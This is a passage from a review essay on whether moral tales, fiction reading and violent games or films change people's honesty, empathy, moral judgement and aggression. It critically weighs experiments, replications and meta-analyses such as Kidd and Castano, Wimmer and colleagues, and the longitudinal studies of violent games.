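In a second experiment by Sai and colleagues, the experimenter told 35 children who had peeked that she would be happy if they told the truth, and only five confessed. Another 35 peekers heard the same assurance after the story of Guo and the flowers, and 13 confessed, about the same proportion as after the story alone. If the story worked only because children learned from it that adults like honesty, the assurance alone should have worked about as well. Children may find an example of a confession going well more convincing than a promise. But the time spent hearing a story may also have contributed,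 since no group heard the assurance after an unrelated story.

Like Bandura's imitation scores, a confession doesn't show the child's reasons. A child who confesses in the hope of praise counts as honest, and so does one who thinks the experimenter deserves the truth.

### Why children miss the moral

Young children often miss the moral of a story. Walker and Lombrozo (2017), in *Explaining the moral of the story*, describe a 1999 experiment by Darcia Narvaez and colleagues with American third and fifth graders. The children heard about a character who stops for petrol, receives too much change and returns it. They then had to pick which of four other stories had the same theme. The correct one was about a character who returns sweets that don't belong to him, but the children most often picked one about someone who pays a restaurant bill and gets change. The third graders, aged about eight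 or nine, did no better than chance.

Joanna Williams and colleagues developed a programme of fourteen lessons to teach second and third graders to find a story's theme. The children learned the morals they had discussed in class but could not find the moral of a new story.

Children can miss the moral of a television programme too. Marie-Louise Mares and Emily Acosta showed five-year-olds a programme meant to teach tolerance of people who are different, in which the characters fear a three-legged dog and later accept him. The children were poor at picking out this lesson, or another episode with the same lesson, and when asked for the moral in their own words they offered "You should be kind to three-legged dogs." A story about inclusion usually has to show exclusion first, so a child who takes it literally has watched characters shun somebody and missed most of the reason for showing it.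 A comprehension test can't show whether that makes the child any less kind.

Walker and Lombrozo found that asking children to explain events in a story could help them grasp its moral. The researchers read stories to 48 children aged five and six, pausing halfway through and again at the end to ask questions. In one story, the tall people of a village laugh at a short boy called Jocko and won't play with him, then change their minds and have a wonderful time. Half of the children were asked to explain an event ("why was Jocko sad?") and the other half only to confirm it ("was Jocko sad?"). The children who explained scored an average of 2.7 out of 4 on tests of whether they had grasped the moral, against 1.8 for the others. When asked for the most important lesson in their own words, 50 per cent of the children who explained gave the moral, compared with 33 per cent of the others. The paper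 reports this second difference as significant, but it is too small to be significant with 24 children in each group.

The second experiment, with 96 children, added a group whom the experimenter told the moral. Children who explained the story's events averaged 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for those who heard the moral and 2.9 for those who only confirmed events. One test used a real-life problem. After a story about families who combine their favourite colours in a painting, the experimenter said that she and her brother had a dollar each and wanted to buy their mother flowers, but the big bunch cost two dollars. On problems of this kind, 84 per cent of the children who had explained events applied the story's lesson, compared with 72 per cent of those who had heard the moral and 63 per cent of those who had only confirmed events. Only the difference between 84 and 63 per cent was significant.

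The three groups remembered the story equally well, so the questions had not simply made children pay more attention. Only 9 per cent of the explanations children gave at the end of the story mentioned its lesson, which suggests that trying to explain helped even when the explanation was poor. Walker and Lombrozo measured whether children understood a moral and could apply it to a described problem, but not whether they then treated anyone better.

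These results help explain the instruction in the peeking experiments. Ding and colleagues point out that children often struggle to see how a story's lesson applies in real life. A child who thinks the Washington story is about cherry trees may not connect it with a covered toy until the experimenter asks the child to be honest like George.

### Human and animal characters

Many moral tales use animals, which might make the lesson harder to apply. Nicole Larsen, Kang Lee and Patricia Ganea tested this with 96 children aged four to six, according to Education Week (2017). A third heard a story about sharing with human characters, a third heard the same story with animals in clothes, and the rest heard a book about seeds. Each child had ten stickers and could give some to another child before and after the reading. The abstract in Neuroscience News' *Human Characters, Not Animals, Teach Children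 Best Moral Lessons* reports that giving rose after the human story and fell after the other two. In the University of Toronto's *Choosing Dora over Franklin*, the researchers add that children who saw the animals as more human shared more after the animal story.

A larger experiment did not find this advantage. Russell and Cain (2022), in *The Animals in Moral Tales*, read 179 children aged three to seven a story about either sharing or being busy, with either human or animal characters. All four groups gave away more stickers afterwards, and the sharing story with human characters did not increase giving more than the others. Because giving also rose after the stories about being busy, the increase may have come from something other than the moral, such as doing the task a second time.

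*Hikaye Kitaplarından Öğrenme*, a Turkish thesis, studied 78 six-year-olds. Realistic stories increased sharing more than stories with humanlike animals or fantasy characters, but the kind of story made no difference to helping or honesty. Helping and honesty scores rose in all groups. The thesis attributes this to hearing stories, but practice could also explain it.

The best evidence on how animal characters affect honesty comes from the Singapore experiment. NUS's *Tails of truth* (2025) reports a sample of more than 200 children. Some heard the Washington story with an elephant or a rat as George. Among three- and four-year-olds, the rat was significantly less effective than the human. The children disliked rats, so the experiment cannot show whether the rat was less effective because he was an animal or because he was a rat.

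## Reading fiction: empathy, moral judgement and sympathetic wrongdoers

Writers argued about how novels affect readers' morals long before psychologists tested it. In 1750 the critic Samuel Johnson wrote that true-to-life fiction can teach people how to behave. But he worried about heroes who mix virtue with vice, because readers who enjoy a character's company may stop minding his faults. In the 1990s the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum was more hopeful. She argued that acting well depends on moral perception, or noticing what matters in a particular situation, and that novelists such as Henry James and Marcel Proust train it. One of her main examples, James's *The Golden Bowl*, is about a husband's affair with his wife's stepmother, so she clearly thought a book could depict wrongdoing and still be morally useful.

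*The Effects of Reading Narrative Fiction on Social and Moral Cognition* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways a story might change a reader's morals. It might improve the reader's understanding of other people, and a well-meaning reader could then use that understanding to treat them better. Or the reader might learn from what happens to the characters, much as the children in Bandura's studies learned from films. Wimmer and colleagues point out that a reader who absorbs a pattern of rewards without understanding it could learn just as well from a villain who prospers.

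Most experiments have tested only whether fiction improves people's understanding of others. They usually compare reading a story with reading another text or nothing, rather than comparing a story that depicts wrongdoing with one that doesn't.

### The 2013 experiments and their replications

The best-known experiments appear in *Reading literary fiction improves theory of mind* (2013), by the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel. In five experiments, adults read a short piece of literary fiction, popular fiction or nonfiction, or read nothing, and then took tests of this ability. In one test, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, they looked at 36 photographs of people's eyes and chose which of four words described each person's state of mind. People who had just read literary fiction did better. Kidd and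 Castano argued that literary characters are complicated and often behave unexpectedly, so readers have to work out what they are thinking, while popular fiction relies more on plot.

The literary texts in the fifth experiment included Alice Munro's "Corrie", a story about an affair and blackmail money. The popular texts included a detective story by Dashiell Hammett. Both groups read about wrongdoing, so the experiment compared styles of writing.

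Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction*, doubted that a few pages could improve a skill that adults practise every day. They also found the p-values in the original paper suspicious. When an effect is real, most significant p-values fall well below the usual threshold of 0.05, but those for three of the four comparisons between literary and popular fiction were very close to it.

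They then repeated the fifth experiment online and reported that it worked. Among 393 participants, those who read literary fiction averaged 27.7 out of 36 on the eyes test and those who read popular fiction averaged 26.2. But the result depended on which participants they excluded. Like Kidd and Castano, they dropped people who averaged less than 30 seconds a page. In an earlier Dutch paper, members of the same team had analysed the same data under different rules, mainly by dropping people who spent less than 30 seconds on any one page, and did not find the effect. Van Kuijk and colleagues thought the stricter rule was arguably better, since someone who skips a page hasn't read the story. Participants also picked one of six online tasks with identical descriptions, so assignment wasn't random.

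In the largest single replication, *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* (2016), three research groups randomly assigned 792 people to literary fiction, popular fiction, nonfiction or no reading. Literary fiction had no significant advantage over any of the others. Kidd and Castano objected that the researchers had included people who never read the texts. According to van Kuijk and colleagues, literary fiction did beat popular fiction once Kidd and Castano removed those people. The replicators replied in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves theory of mind* that even this reanalysis did not reproduce the original pattern of results.

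Kidd and Castano (2019) later ran three more experiments, all preregistered. In *Reading literary fiction and theory of mind*, they report one successful replication and two failures that they considered uninformative. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists six attempts in its entry *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, of which four failed, one was mixed and one succeeded. The success and one of the failures are van Kuijk and colleagues' two analyses of the same data, so the six attempts cover five datasets.

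### Seventy experiments together

*Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition* (Dodell-Feder and Tamir, 2017), the first meta-analysis of such experiments, pooled 14 studies and found an average benefit of g = 0.15 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.29). The result was fragile, because leaving out any one of four particular studies made it statistically non-significant. Dodell-Feder and Tamir found no differences between kinds of comparison or kinds of test, but warned that they probably had too little data to detect them.

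The first meta-analysis in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) covers five times as many experiments. It combines 371 effect sizes from 70 experiments, in which about 5,600 people read fiction and 5,500 did something else. The average benefit was almost the same (g = 0.14, interval 0.06 to 0.21). The table shows how it varied by outcome.

| Outcome | Effect sizes | Average g | 95% interval |
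|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 106 | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Mentalising | 80 | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Moral cognition | 79 | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| Judgements of outgroups | 52 | 0.14 | −0.07 to 0.35 |
| Knowledge | 44 | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.32 |
| Other thinking | 9 | 0.25 | −0.07 to 0.57 |

Only the effects on empathy and mentalising are reliably above zero. However, Wimmer and colleagues found no significant differences between the outcomes, so these results don't show that fiction improves empathy but not moral thinking. The data are compatible with no effect on moral cognition and with an effect as large as the one on empathy. A large average benefit or harm is very unlikely for the short texts that most of these experiments used.

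"Moral cognition" covers a mixture of measures. One task measures moral judgement by having people rate how permissible various actions are. Another measures self-image by timing how quickly they pair words such as "me" with words such as "honest", on the theory that people who see themselves as moral will be faster. None of the moral tasks that Wimmer and colleagues give as examples requires people to explain their reasons, so we can infer little about moral reasoning from the figure of 0.08.

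### What fiction is compared with, and who does the measuring

Fiction had an average effect of 0.23 compared with reading nothing, but only 0.10 compared with reading nonfiction, so much of its apparent benefit may come from reading in general. Written fiction had a larger effect than fiction on screen, by 0.31, though this figure comes from only 14 effect sizes.

Even the comparison with nonfiction is often unfair. Researchers have tended to compare a story about people with an expository article on another subject, so the texts differ in subject, in whether they tell a story, and in whether they are fiction. In 2022, Wimmer and colleagues tried to separate these differences. They had 340 people each read about 6,000 words on grief from a novel about a widow, Joan Didion's memoir of losing her husband, or a textbook on grief counselling. The three groups did not differ on any social or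 moral measure. In a second experiment, 104 people spent a week reading a whole book, and the kind of book again made no difference, either immediately afterwards or a week later.

Those null results are not decisive. The first experiment had about 110 people per group, so it would usually have missed an effect as small as 0.14. But the null results do count against the stronger claims for fiction, and the second experiment tested those claims more fairly than a single short story does.

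Another reason for caution is that many empathy scores come from questionnaires on which people rate statements such as "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me". Someone who has just read a moving story may want to agree, or may have guessed what the experiment is about. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.18 for self-reports and 0.11 for performance tests, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect on performance tests was still reliably above zero, so self-report alone can't explain the benefit.

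Publication bias might explain more of it. The average effect was 0.18 in published experiments and 0.04 in unpublished ones, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). A typical experiment had about 50 people in each group, which gave it an 11 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14. Other checks found little sign of bias, but Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that those checks can't rule out unpublished null results.

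The length of the text made no detectable difference, although longer texts should help more if reading improves empathy through practice. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that a story may only make people temporarily more inclined to think about minds. But most of the texts were between 1,500 and 6,000 words long, and a single short story is unlikely to transform a reader's character. Nussbaum's claim was about careful reading of demanding novels, which these experiments barely tested.

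They also provide little evidence about harm, because only a fifth of the effect sizes concerned anything undesirable, such as prejudice. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that whether regularly reading fiction has bad effects remains an open and crucial question.

### People who read fiction all their lives

The second meta-analysis by Wimmer and colleagues covers long-term reading. It pools 559 correlations from 114 studies with about 30,500 participants. Many of these studies measured reading with an Author Recognition Test, which asks people to pick real authors out of a list that includes invented names. The test doesn't rely on people's own claims about how much they read.

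People who had read more fiction scored higher on most outcomes, with an average correlation of 0.16. The correlation was strongest for verbal abilities (0.43), followed by general cognitive abilities (0.26), and was much weaker for empathy (0.11) and mentalising (0.09). Moral cognition was the only outcome without a reliable association (0.08, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.17).

The estimate for moral cognition is almost identical to the one for mentalising but was not statistically significant because it was less precise, though Wimmer and colleagues call the absence of a significant association striking. The association is tiny in any case, as a correlation of 0.08 means that reading and moral cognition share less than 1 per cent of their variation.

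None of this shows that novels make people cleverer or kinder. Intelligent people may enjoy reading more. Education could also increase both reading and test scores, and the analysis used raw correlations, which don't correct for it. Vocabulary may explain part of the link with mentalising, because the eyes test asks people to choose between words for subtle states of mind, and van Kuijk and colleagues cite evidence that scores depend largely on vocabulary.

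### Stories about wrongdoing and judgements of real acts

The averages above combine stories that depict wrongdoing with stories that don't. To learn whether depicted wrongdoing changes moral judgement, researchers have to look at what the stories contain and then ask readers to judge acts outside them.

The Dutch literary scholar Frank Hakemulder did this in experiments published in 2000 as *The Moral Laboratory*. In one of them, Dutch students read either a chapter of a novel about the hard life of an Algerian woman or an essay on women's rights in Algeria. Those who read the chapter were less willing to accept the country's norms for relations between men and women. They were judging real practices rather than a character, and reading about the wrong made them more critical of it. But the story was sympathetic to the victim, so we can't tell from this experiment what a story told from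 the oppressor's viewpoint would have done. Some of Hakemulder's experiments were also very small. One included groups of only 12 people, the smallest in Wimmer and colleagues' first meta-analysis.

In their 2019 replications, Kidd and Castano also measured how much people considered intentions when judging actions. They expected literary fiction to make people give intentions more weight, as Piaget's older children did when judging the boy who broke the cups. One experiment showed this effect, one showed no effect and one showed the opposite. The safest assumption is therefore that a short literary text has no consistent effect on such judgements.

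Jessica Black and Jennifer Barnes studied reading habits instead. According to OnFiction (2024), a blog on the psychology of fiction, they found in a 2021 paper that people who read more considered more acts morally permissible. They took this as support for a theory of moral boundary erosion, which holds that repeatedly imagining wrongdoing makes it seem less wrong. Because the judgements were about acts in general, this is the kind of evidence needed to support worries about dark novels.

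There are good reasons to doubt that interpretation. People who read more nonfiction were also more permissive, which suggests that the cause may be something else about people who read, such as their education or politics, rather than villains in novels. Differences between adult and young adult fiction were small and inconsistent across studies. Greater permissiveness also isn't always a moral decline. The type of task that Black and Barnes used includes people who cause harm without expecting to, and a reader who excuses an accident may be paying more attention to the person's intentions.

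### Liking a wrongdoer

Audiences often like characters who do terrible things, such as the gangster in *The Sopranos* or the chemistry teacher who makes drugs in *Breaking Bad*. The appeal of these antiheroes is hard to explain under an older theory of entertainment, according to which viewers judge what characters do and then like the ones who behave well.

In 2004 the media psychologist Arthur Raney proposed that the order is often reversed. Viewers know from similar stories who the hero is, like him almost at once, and then interpret whatever he does so that they can go on liking him. Raney borrowed Bandura's idea of moral disengagement, the ways people avoid feeling guilty about their own wrongdoing, such as by telling themselves that the victim deserved it, that someone else was responsible, or that a greater good required it. A viewer can do the same for a character, for instance by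 thinking that the gangster only kills other gangsters.

Framing affects how easily people do this. Maja Krakowiak and Mina Tsay-Vogel had people read about a character who behaves badly, varying his motive and the outcome. Readers excused the behaviour more when he acted for someone else's sake. Heinz would benefit from the same leniency, because he steals the drug for his wife.

But these studies measured how people felt about a character and his acts within the story. Excusing a fictional killer may be part of enjoying the story, like accepting an implausible plot. It would matter morally if people also excused real killers, or if making excuses for characters made them quicker to excuse themselves, but ratings of a character can't show whether either happens.

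The same limitation applies to research on villains who resemble the audience. In ordinary life, people tend to keep their distance from bad people who resemble them, because the comparison is uncomfortable. In a 2020 paper, Rebecca Krause and Derek Rucker hypothesized that fiction removes this discomfort. They used data from a website where people take a personality quiz and become fans of fictional characters. Users were drawn to both villains and heroes whose personalities resembled their own.

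Krause and Rucker thought that a story gives people a safe place to explore a darker version of themselves. That seems plausible, and it could be good or bad for them. A vain reader might recognise vanity in a villain and dislike it, or might find it glamorous. The study measured attraction to characters, and not whether fans approved of what the villains did or became more like them. (Language models raise a similar question, because training can change which character, or persona, a model writes as.)

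### Imaginative resistance

Readers will accept a narrator's claim that a man turned into an insect or travelled back in time, but they resist some moral claims. If the narrator says that a mother did the right thing in killing her baby because it was a girl, most readers accept that the killing happened in the story but refuse to accept that it was right, even there. They conclude that the narrator is wicked or mistaken. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. The example of the mother comes from Kendall Walton, and David Hume noticed the problem in 1757.

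One explanation is that readers cannot imagine something morally impossible. The philosopher Tamar Gendler rejected this, since readers cope well with stories that are impossible in other ways. She argued instead that readers are unwilling to imagine it. On her account, they suspect that an author who calls the killing right is also asking them to see the real world that way, and they resist because they don't want to.

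*Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* agrees with Gendler that impossibility isn't enough to explain the resistance, but proposes a different cause. Readers also resist some claims that have nothing to do with morals. If a narrator repeats a feeble joke and adds that it was hilarious, readers will not find it any funnier. Whether a joke is funny depends on more basic facts, such as its wording, just as whether a killing is wrong depends on facts such as who died and why. An author can choose the basic facts freely, but can't then declare that the usual conclusion doesn't follow from them.

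If Gendler is right, readers actively guard their own moral views while they read. If the structure of the concepts explains their resistance instead, readers are applying their ordinary moral standards to the story and may not be guarding anything. Under either explanation, readers don't adopt a moral view just because a narrator asserts it.

Some genres probably weaken the resistance. Shen-yi Liao, Nina Strohminger and Chandra Sripada found that people accepted a morally repugnant claim more readily in an Aztec myth than in a police story. They may have been more open to influence from the myth, or they may have felt safer playing along because a myth is so obviously not about their own lives. The researchers asked what was right within the story, so the study can't distinguish these possibilities.

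Resistance offers little protection against the influence that worried Johnson, though. A story about a likeable murderer can make the audience hope that he escapes without claiming that murder is right, and people can hope for that without giving up any moral belief. Resistance also doesn't extend to ordinary facts. Wimmer and colleagues cite several experiments in which readers picked up false information from fiction, even though they knew that authors make things up. One proposed reason is that people remember a claim but forget where they read it. A reader of thrillers might therefore reject the idea that torture is right but still come to believe that it works, which could make torture easier to excuse in a real case.

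## Violent games and screen violence

In *Grand Theft Auto*, a player can advance by robbing shops, running over pedestrians and firing rockets at the police. Unlike someone watching a film or reading a novel, the player chooses to commit these acts in the game. Most studies of violent games have measured aggressive behaviour, often by asking young people or their parents about fighting and hitting. A few smaller studies have asked children what they think about violence and why.

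Psychologists disagree sharply about this research. According to *Prospective Investigation of Video Game Use in Children and Subsequent Conduct Disorder*, 230 scholars wrote to the American Psychological Association (APA) in 2013, warning that the evidence was too inconsistent to support policy statements on media violence. Two years later, an APA task force reviewed 170 studies and concluded that violent games were consistently related to more aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings (Bailey, 2016, *Violent Video Games Don't Cause Gamers to Stick More Pins*).

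### Two meta-analyses with similar results

Much of the case that violent games affect players comes from a 2010 meta-analysis by the psychologist Craig Anderson and colleagues. According to *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, they concluded that violent games are a causal risk factor for aggression and reduce empathy and helpfulness. In experiments, the average correlation between violent games and aggressive behaviour was 0.18. In 2017 Joseph Hilgard and two colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that publication bias had exaggerated the short-term effects. Anderson and two co-authors accepted that publication bias had distorted the literature, but thought the true effects were only modestly smaller than the 2010 estimates.

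Experiments also measure aggression in artificial ways, such as counting the pins players stick in a voodoo doll. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson, a prominent sceptic, criticises researchers for using such measures to answer questions about violence in society. Longitudinal studies are closer to parents' concerns because they cover children's behaviour outside the laboratory.

*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 such studies with over 17,000 participants. All the studies measured physical aggression at least twice, so the researchers could test whether violent games predicted later aggression among children who started out equally aggressive. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) pooled 28 samples with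 about 21,000 participants. The table shows both teams' estimates, which are regression coefficients on a scale similar to a correlation's.

| Studies pooled | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 studies (2018), adjusted for earlier aggression | 0.106 | 0.078 to 0.134 |
| 24 studies (2018), adjusted for all available factors | 0.078 | 0.053 to 0.102 |
| 28 studies (2020) | 0.059 | 0.034 to 0.084 |
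| The 10 of those 28 with the best methods | 0.012 | −0.010 to 0.034 |

The estimates of 0.078 and 0.059 are compatible, as expected, since the second team took most of its studies from the first. But the two teams drew opposite conclusions. *Children's Violent Video Game Play Associated with Increased Physical Aggressive Behavior* (2018), a press release from Dartmouth, where Prescott and colleagues worked, calls the doubters "a vocal minority". Drummond and colleagues concluded that the studies do not support a meaningful long-term link.

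In *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis "Wars" on Violent Video Games*, Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele compared the whole range of effects in the rival meta-analyses instead of only their averages. They concluded from all of the meta-analyses that violent games increase aggression in the vast majority of settings, but almost always by very little. Mathur and VanderWeele are probably right about the size of the estimates. It is harder to establish whether the games cause the aggression, because pooling studies does not remove a flaw that most of them share.

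### What a correlation of 0.08 means

In Scientific American's *Do Violent Video Games Trigger Aggression?*, Ferguson calls a correlation of 0.08 essentially meaningless because it accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in aggression. Jay Hull, who co-wrote the 2018 meta-analysis, replies with figures from an earlier study of his that found an effect of 0.083. The researchers followed children who had not been sent to the head teacher in the previous month. Over the next eight months, 4.8 per cent of those who rarely played violent games were sent to the head for fighting, compared with 9 per cent of those who played them often.

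Both men are describing the same result. If the two groups of children were equally large, the difference between 4.8 and 9 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.083. The risk almost doubles, but 91 per cent of the frequent players did not get in trouble for fighting, so knowing what a child plays helps little in predicting who will fight.

The effect would also be about as large as the average benefit of reading fiction in experiments. A correlation of 0.08 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.16, and the pooled experiments on fiction gave a d of 0.14. Anyone who dismisses the harm from violent games as too small should also dismiss claims that novels improve empathy. But an effect of this size could still matter across millions of children, if it is real.

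Drummond and colleagues decided before their analysis to treat any correlation below 0.10 as not supporting a meaningful link. They admit the threshold is debatable, and report that one reviewer argued for about 0.04 and another for about 0.2. Their better argument is that flaws in a study can easily produce a correlation of 0.06. For example, some boys may find it funny to exaggerate both their gaming and their fights on a questionnaire, and a few of them would create a small correlation even if games had no effect.

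### Do better studies find smaller effects?

Drummond and colleagues tested this argument by giving each study up to six points for good practice. Seventeen studies used a standardised measure of aggression, which prevents researchers from choosing a scoring method that suits their hypothesis. The average effect in these studies was 0.026, against 0.113 in the other 11. Studies that relied on independent ratings of how violent the games were had an average effect of 0.028, against 0.079 for the rest. The effect was also larger when researchers cited no work that disagreed with them (0.114, against 0.032 for the rest), which suggests that their expectations may have influenced their results.

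This is a serious problem for the claimed effect, because random measurement error normally makes correlations smaller, so better measures should have shown a stronger link. But the analysis of the ten best studies was exploratory, and the scoring system came from researchers with a known position. Ferguson also ran both studies that received a point for preregistration. Some of the measures that earned points, such as the Child Behaviour Checklist, help clinicians identify children with serious problems and could miss a slight increase in pushing and shoving among ordinary children.

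Ferguson also co-wrote *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force*, which reports that the task force's meta-analysis was difficult to reproduce. Some of the studies in it did not appear to contain relevant data, and the task force had left out many others. In the new analysis, violent games had negligible relationships with aggressive or helpful behaviour, small ones with aggressive thoughts and feelings, and stronger ones with desensitisation (growing used to violence). Ferguson and his co-authors thought poor methods and researchers' expectations had inflated even these relationships, especially in experiments.

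The other side makes the same complaint about studies with null results. In 2019 Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein published a preregistered survey of British 14- and 15-year-olds and their carers, and found no link between violent games and aggression. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) describes a reanalysis of their public data that recoded how violent the games were, changed the statistical adjustments and found a link. The paper argues that Przybylski and Weinstein adjusted for too much, which can hide a real effect. If years of violent games have already made a boy aggressive, adjusting for his existing aggression removes part of the games' effect. But a researcher who adjusts for too little will blame games for differences that have other causes, and researchers cannot tell from the data which choice is right.

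Most of these studies also rely on young people's own accounts of what they play. Niklas Johannes and colleagues (2022) criticise this and measured playing time directly. They followed 1,092 players of the shooting game *Apex Legends* and 1,488 players of *Outriders* over three waves about two weeks apart, according to PsyPost. They found no discernible effect of playing time on aggressive feelings, but did not measure aggressive acts.

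### A two-month experiment

Most experiments on violent games are very short. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) examined the experiments in two major meta-analyses and found that half had people play for 15 minutes or less. Experimenters usually tested for effects straight afterwards.

To study the effects of habitual play, Kühn and colleagues randomly assigned 90 German adults who rarely played games to *Grand Theft Auto V*, the peaceful life simulation *The Sims 3*, or no game. The researchers asked both game groups to play for at least half an hour a day for two months, and the groups averaged 35 hours of *Grand Theft Auto* and 32 hours of *The Sims*. Everyone took a long series of tests covering aggression, empathy, impulsiveness and mood before the two months began, at least a day after they ended, and again two months later.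 One questionnaire measured moral disengagement, the habit Bandura described of excusing one's own wrongdoing.

The researchers ran 208 statistical comparisons between *Grand Theft Auto* players and the other groups. They expected about ten significant results by chance and found eight, only three of which suggested harm. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In one task, people completed word fragments that could become either aggressive or harmless words, such as "ki__", which could become "kill" or "kiss". The share of aggressive words rose more among *Grand Theft Auto* players than among *Sims* players. But it rose about as much among people who had played no game, so the violence in *Grand Theft Auto* probably wasn't the reason.

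Kühn and colleagues call this strong evidence against harmful effects in adults. That is too confident, because only 77 people completed the two months, about 25 in each group. The researchers calculated that the trial could reliably detect a correlation of 0.16 or larger, twice the size of the effect at issue. The trial is therefore evidence against the older experiments' estimate of 0.18, but not against an estimate of 0.08. It also provides no evidence about children.

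### The Czech adolescents

A longitudinal study can also mislead by mixing up differences between people with changes within one person. Suppose Jan generally plays violent games more than Petr does and gets into more fights. Differences in their families, friends or temperaments may explain this. If Petr starts playing violent games more than he usually does, and then fights more than usual, his family and temperament are a less likely explanation because they have mostly stayed the same.

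Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2024), in *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?*, separated the two. They surveyed 3,010 Czech adolescents, aged 11 to 16 at the start, four times at six-month intervals. Participants named up to three games they played most, and independent ratings supplied a violence score for each. Questionnaires measured physical and verbal aggression and two kinds of empathy: understanding other people's feelings and sharing them.

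Adolescents who generally played more violent games were also more physically (r = 0.24) and verbally (r = 0.12) aggressive, but slightly better at understanding other people's feelings (r = 0.08). Within individuals, however, none of the 12 estimated effects of violent games on later aggression or empathy was significant. There were a few signs of influence in the other direction. For example, adolescents who had become better at sharing other people's feelings by the third survey played less violent games by the fourth.

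Only 1,052 participants remained in this study's fourth wave, and the confidence intervals typically extended about 0.09 on either side of the estimate, so the study could have missed an effect of 0.08 in any one six-month period. But the three estimates for physical aggression were −0.02, −0.08 and 0.06, which together do not suggest harm.

*Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026), by Zhaojun Teng and Brad Bushman, lists six objections to the Czech study, including the missing data and the use of causal language. Teng and Bushman also reanalysed the data and found a strong link between violent games and aggression when they compared different people, but the link was negative within individuals. An increase in violent games also predicted a later fall in adolescents' understanding of other people's feelings.

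In *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (2026), Lacko, Machackova and Smahel reply that the fall in empathy disappears under a stricter version of Teng and Bushman's own model. They also found errors in the violence scores the two critics calculated. For one participant, whose games scored 2, 4 and 3, the critics' data gave an average of 4 instead of 3. Lacko and colleagues concede that some of their own results change with how they score violence, but none of the versions they tried consistently supported the idea that games make adolescents more aggressive or less empathetic.

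Teng and Bushman point out that a study beginning at age 11 enrolls many children after years of play, so any harm may already have happened and would show up only as a difference between people. Lacko and colleagues reply that the effects should then differ between younger and older adolescents, which neither analysis found. This reply isn't conclusive, since harm could occur in early childhood and then stop growing, but studying teenagers can't confirm such an effect. In both analyses, when these adolescents played more violent games, their aggression did not later rise.

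### Violent films and crime

In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009), the economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna compared the daily audiences of American blockbusters from 1995 to 2004 with the number of assaults on the same days. For every extra million people who watched a violent film, violent crime fell by 1.1 to 1.3 per cent between six in the evening and midnight. It fell by a larger percentage between midnight and six in the morning, when the films were over. They estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

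The evening result is easy to explain, as people in a cinema can't start a fight in a bar. Dahl and DellaVigna suggest that assaults also fall after midnight because violent films attract the people most likely to be violent, who then drink less than they otherwise would have. The study therefore doesn't show that watching violence calms anyone down. A nonviolent film that drew the same young men might have prevented as many assaults, or more. The study also doesn't contradict the laboratory experiments, which compare a violent film or game with a nonviolent one rather than with a night of drinking. Dahl and DellaVigna found no sign of a delayed rise in crime over the next three weeks, but their method could not detect effects that take years to appear.

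Long-term crime trends are much weaker evidence. Scientific American's *GTA has always raised anxieties over video games and violence* reports that violent crime in the United States fell by 49 per cent between 1993 and 2022, while games became far more popular. Bushman responds that crime would have fallen further without violent games. Nobody can test that from the trend alone, because so much else changed over the same period. The figures make it hard to believe that games have a large effect on serious violence, but the APA's 2015 resolution had not linked games to violent crime.

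### How violent media might make people aggressive

Anderson and Bushman's General Aggression Model is the main theory behind the claim that violent media are harmful. As Lacko and colleagues describe it, violent media affect thoughts, feelings and arousal in the short term, and repeated exposure gradually changes personality.

One short-term process is priming, in which violence on the screen brings aggressive thoughts to mind. Someone who has just played a shooting game might then take an accidental push as an attack. Kühn and colleagues cite evidence that priming lasts less than five minutes. If so, it could explain laboratory results but little about a child's behaviour at school the next day. Other researchers have failed to find priming at all.

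Arousal is a different explanation. A player who is still excited from a fast game may react more strongly to an insult. But an exciting game without violence should then have the same effect. *Violent or competitive?* reports a 2025 experiment on adolescents' online aggression in which violent material led to more aggression than competitive material did. This suggests that the excitement of competing is not the whole explanation. Of the texts, videos and games tested, videos led to the most aggression, which doesn't fit the common belief that committing violence on screen is worse than watching it. However, the adolescents in the game condition had to punish an opponent, and may have held back to look good, according to the paper.

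Desensitisation would take longer. Bushman says that players of violent games become numb to violent images and come to think that aggression is no big deal. These are separate claims, since a surgeon can get used to blood without caring less about patients. The evidence for the second claim is weak. Kühn and colleagues found no loss of empathy after two months of *Grand Theft Auto*, and the Czech adolescents showed no reliable loss over 18 months. *Habitual violent media exposure does not bias facial emotional processing* found that regular players of violent and non-violent games recognised emotions in faces equally well, though its volunteers varied little in how aggressive they were. Science in Poland's *Violent video games are not as harmful as commonly believed, study finds* reports that the psychologist Ewa Międzobrodzka found adolescents aged 12 to 16 were worse at taking another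 person's perspective immediately after playing a violent game, but found no consistent lasting harm to most of the abilities she tested.

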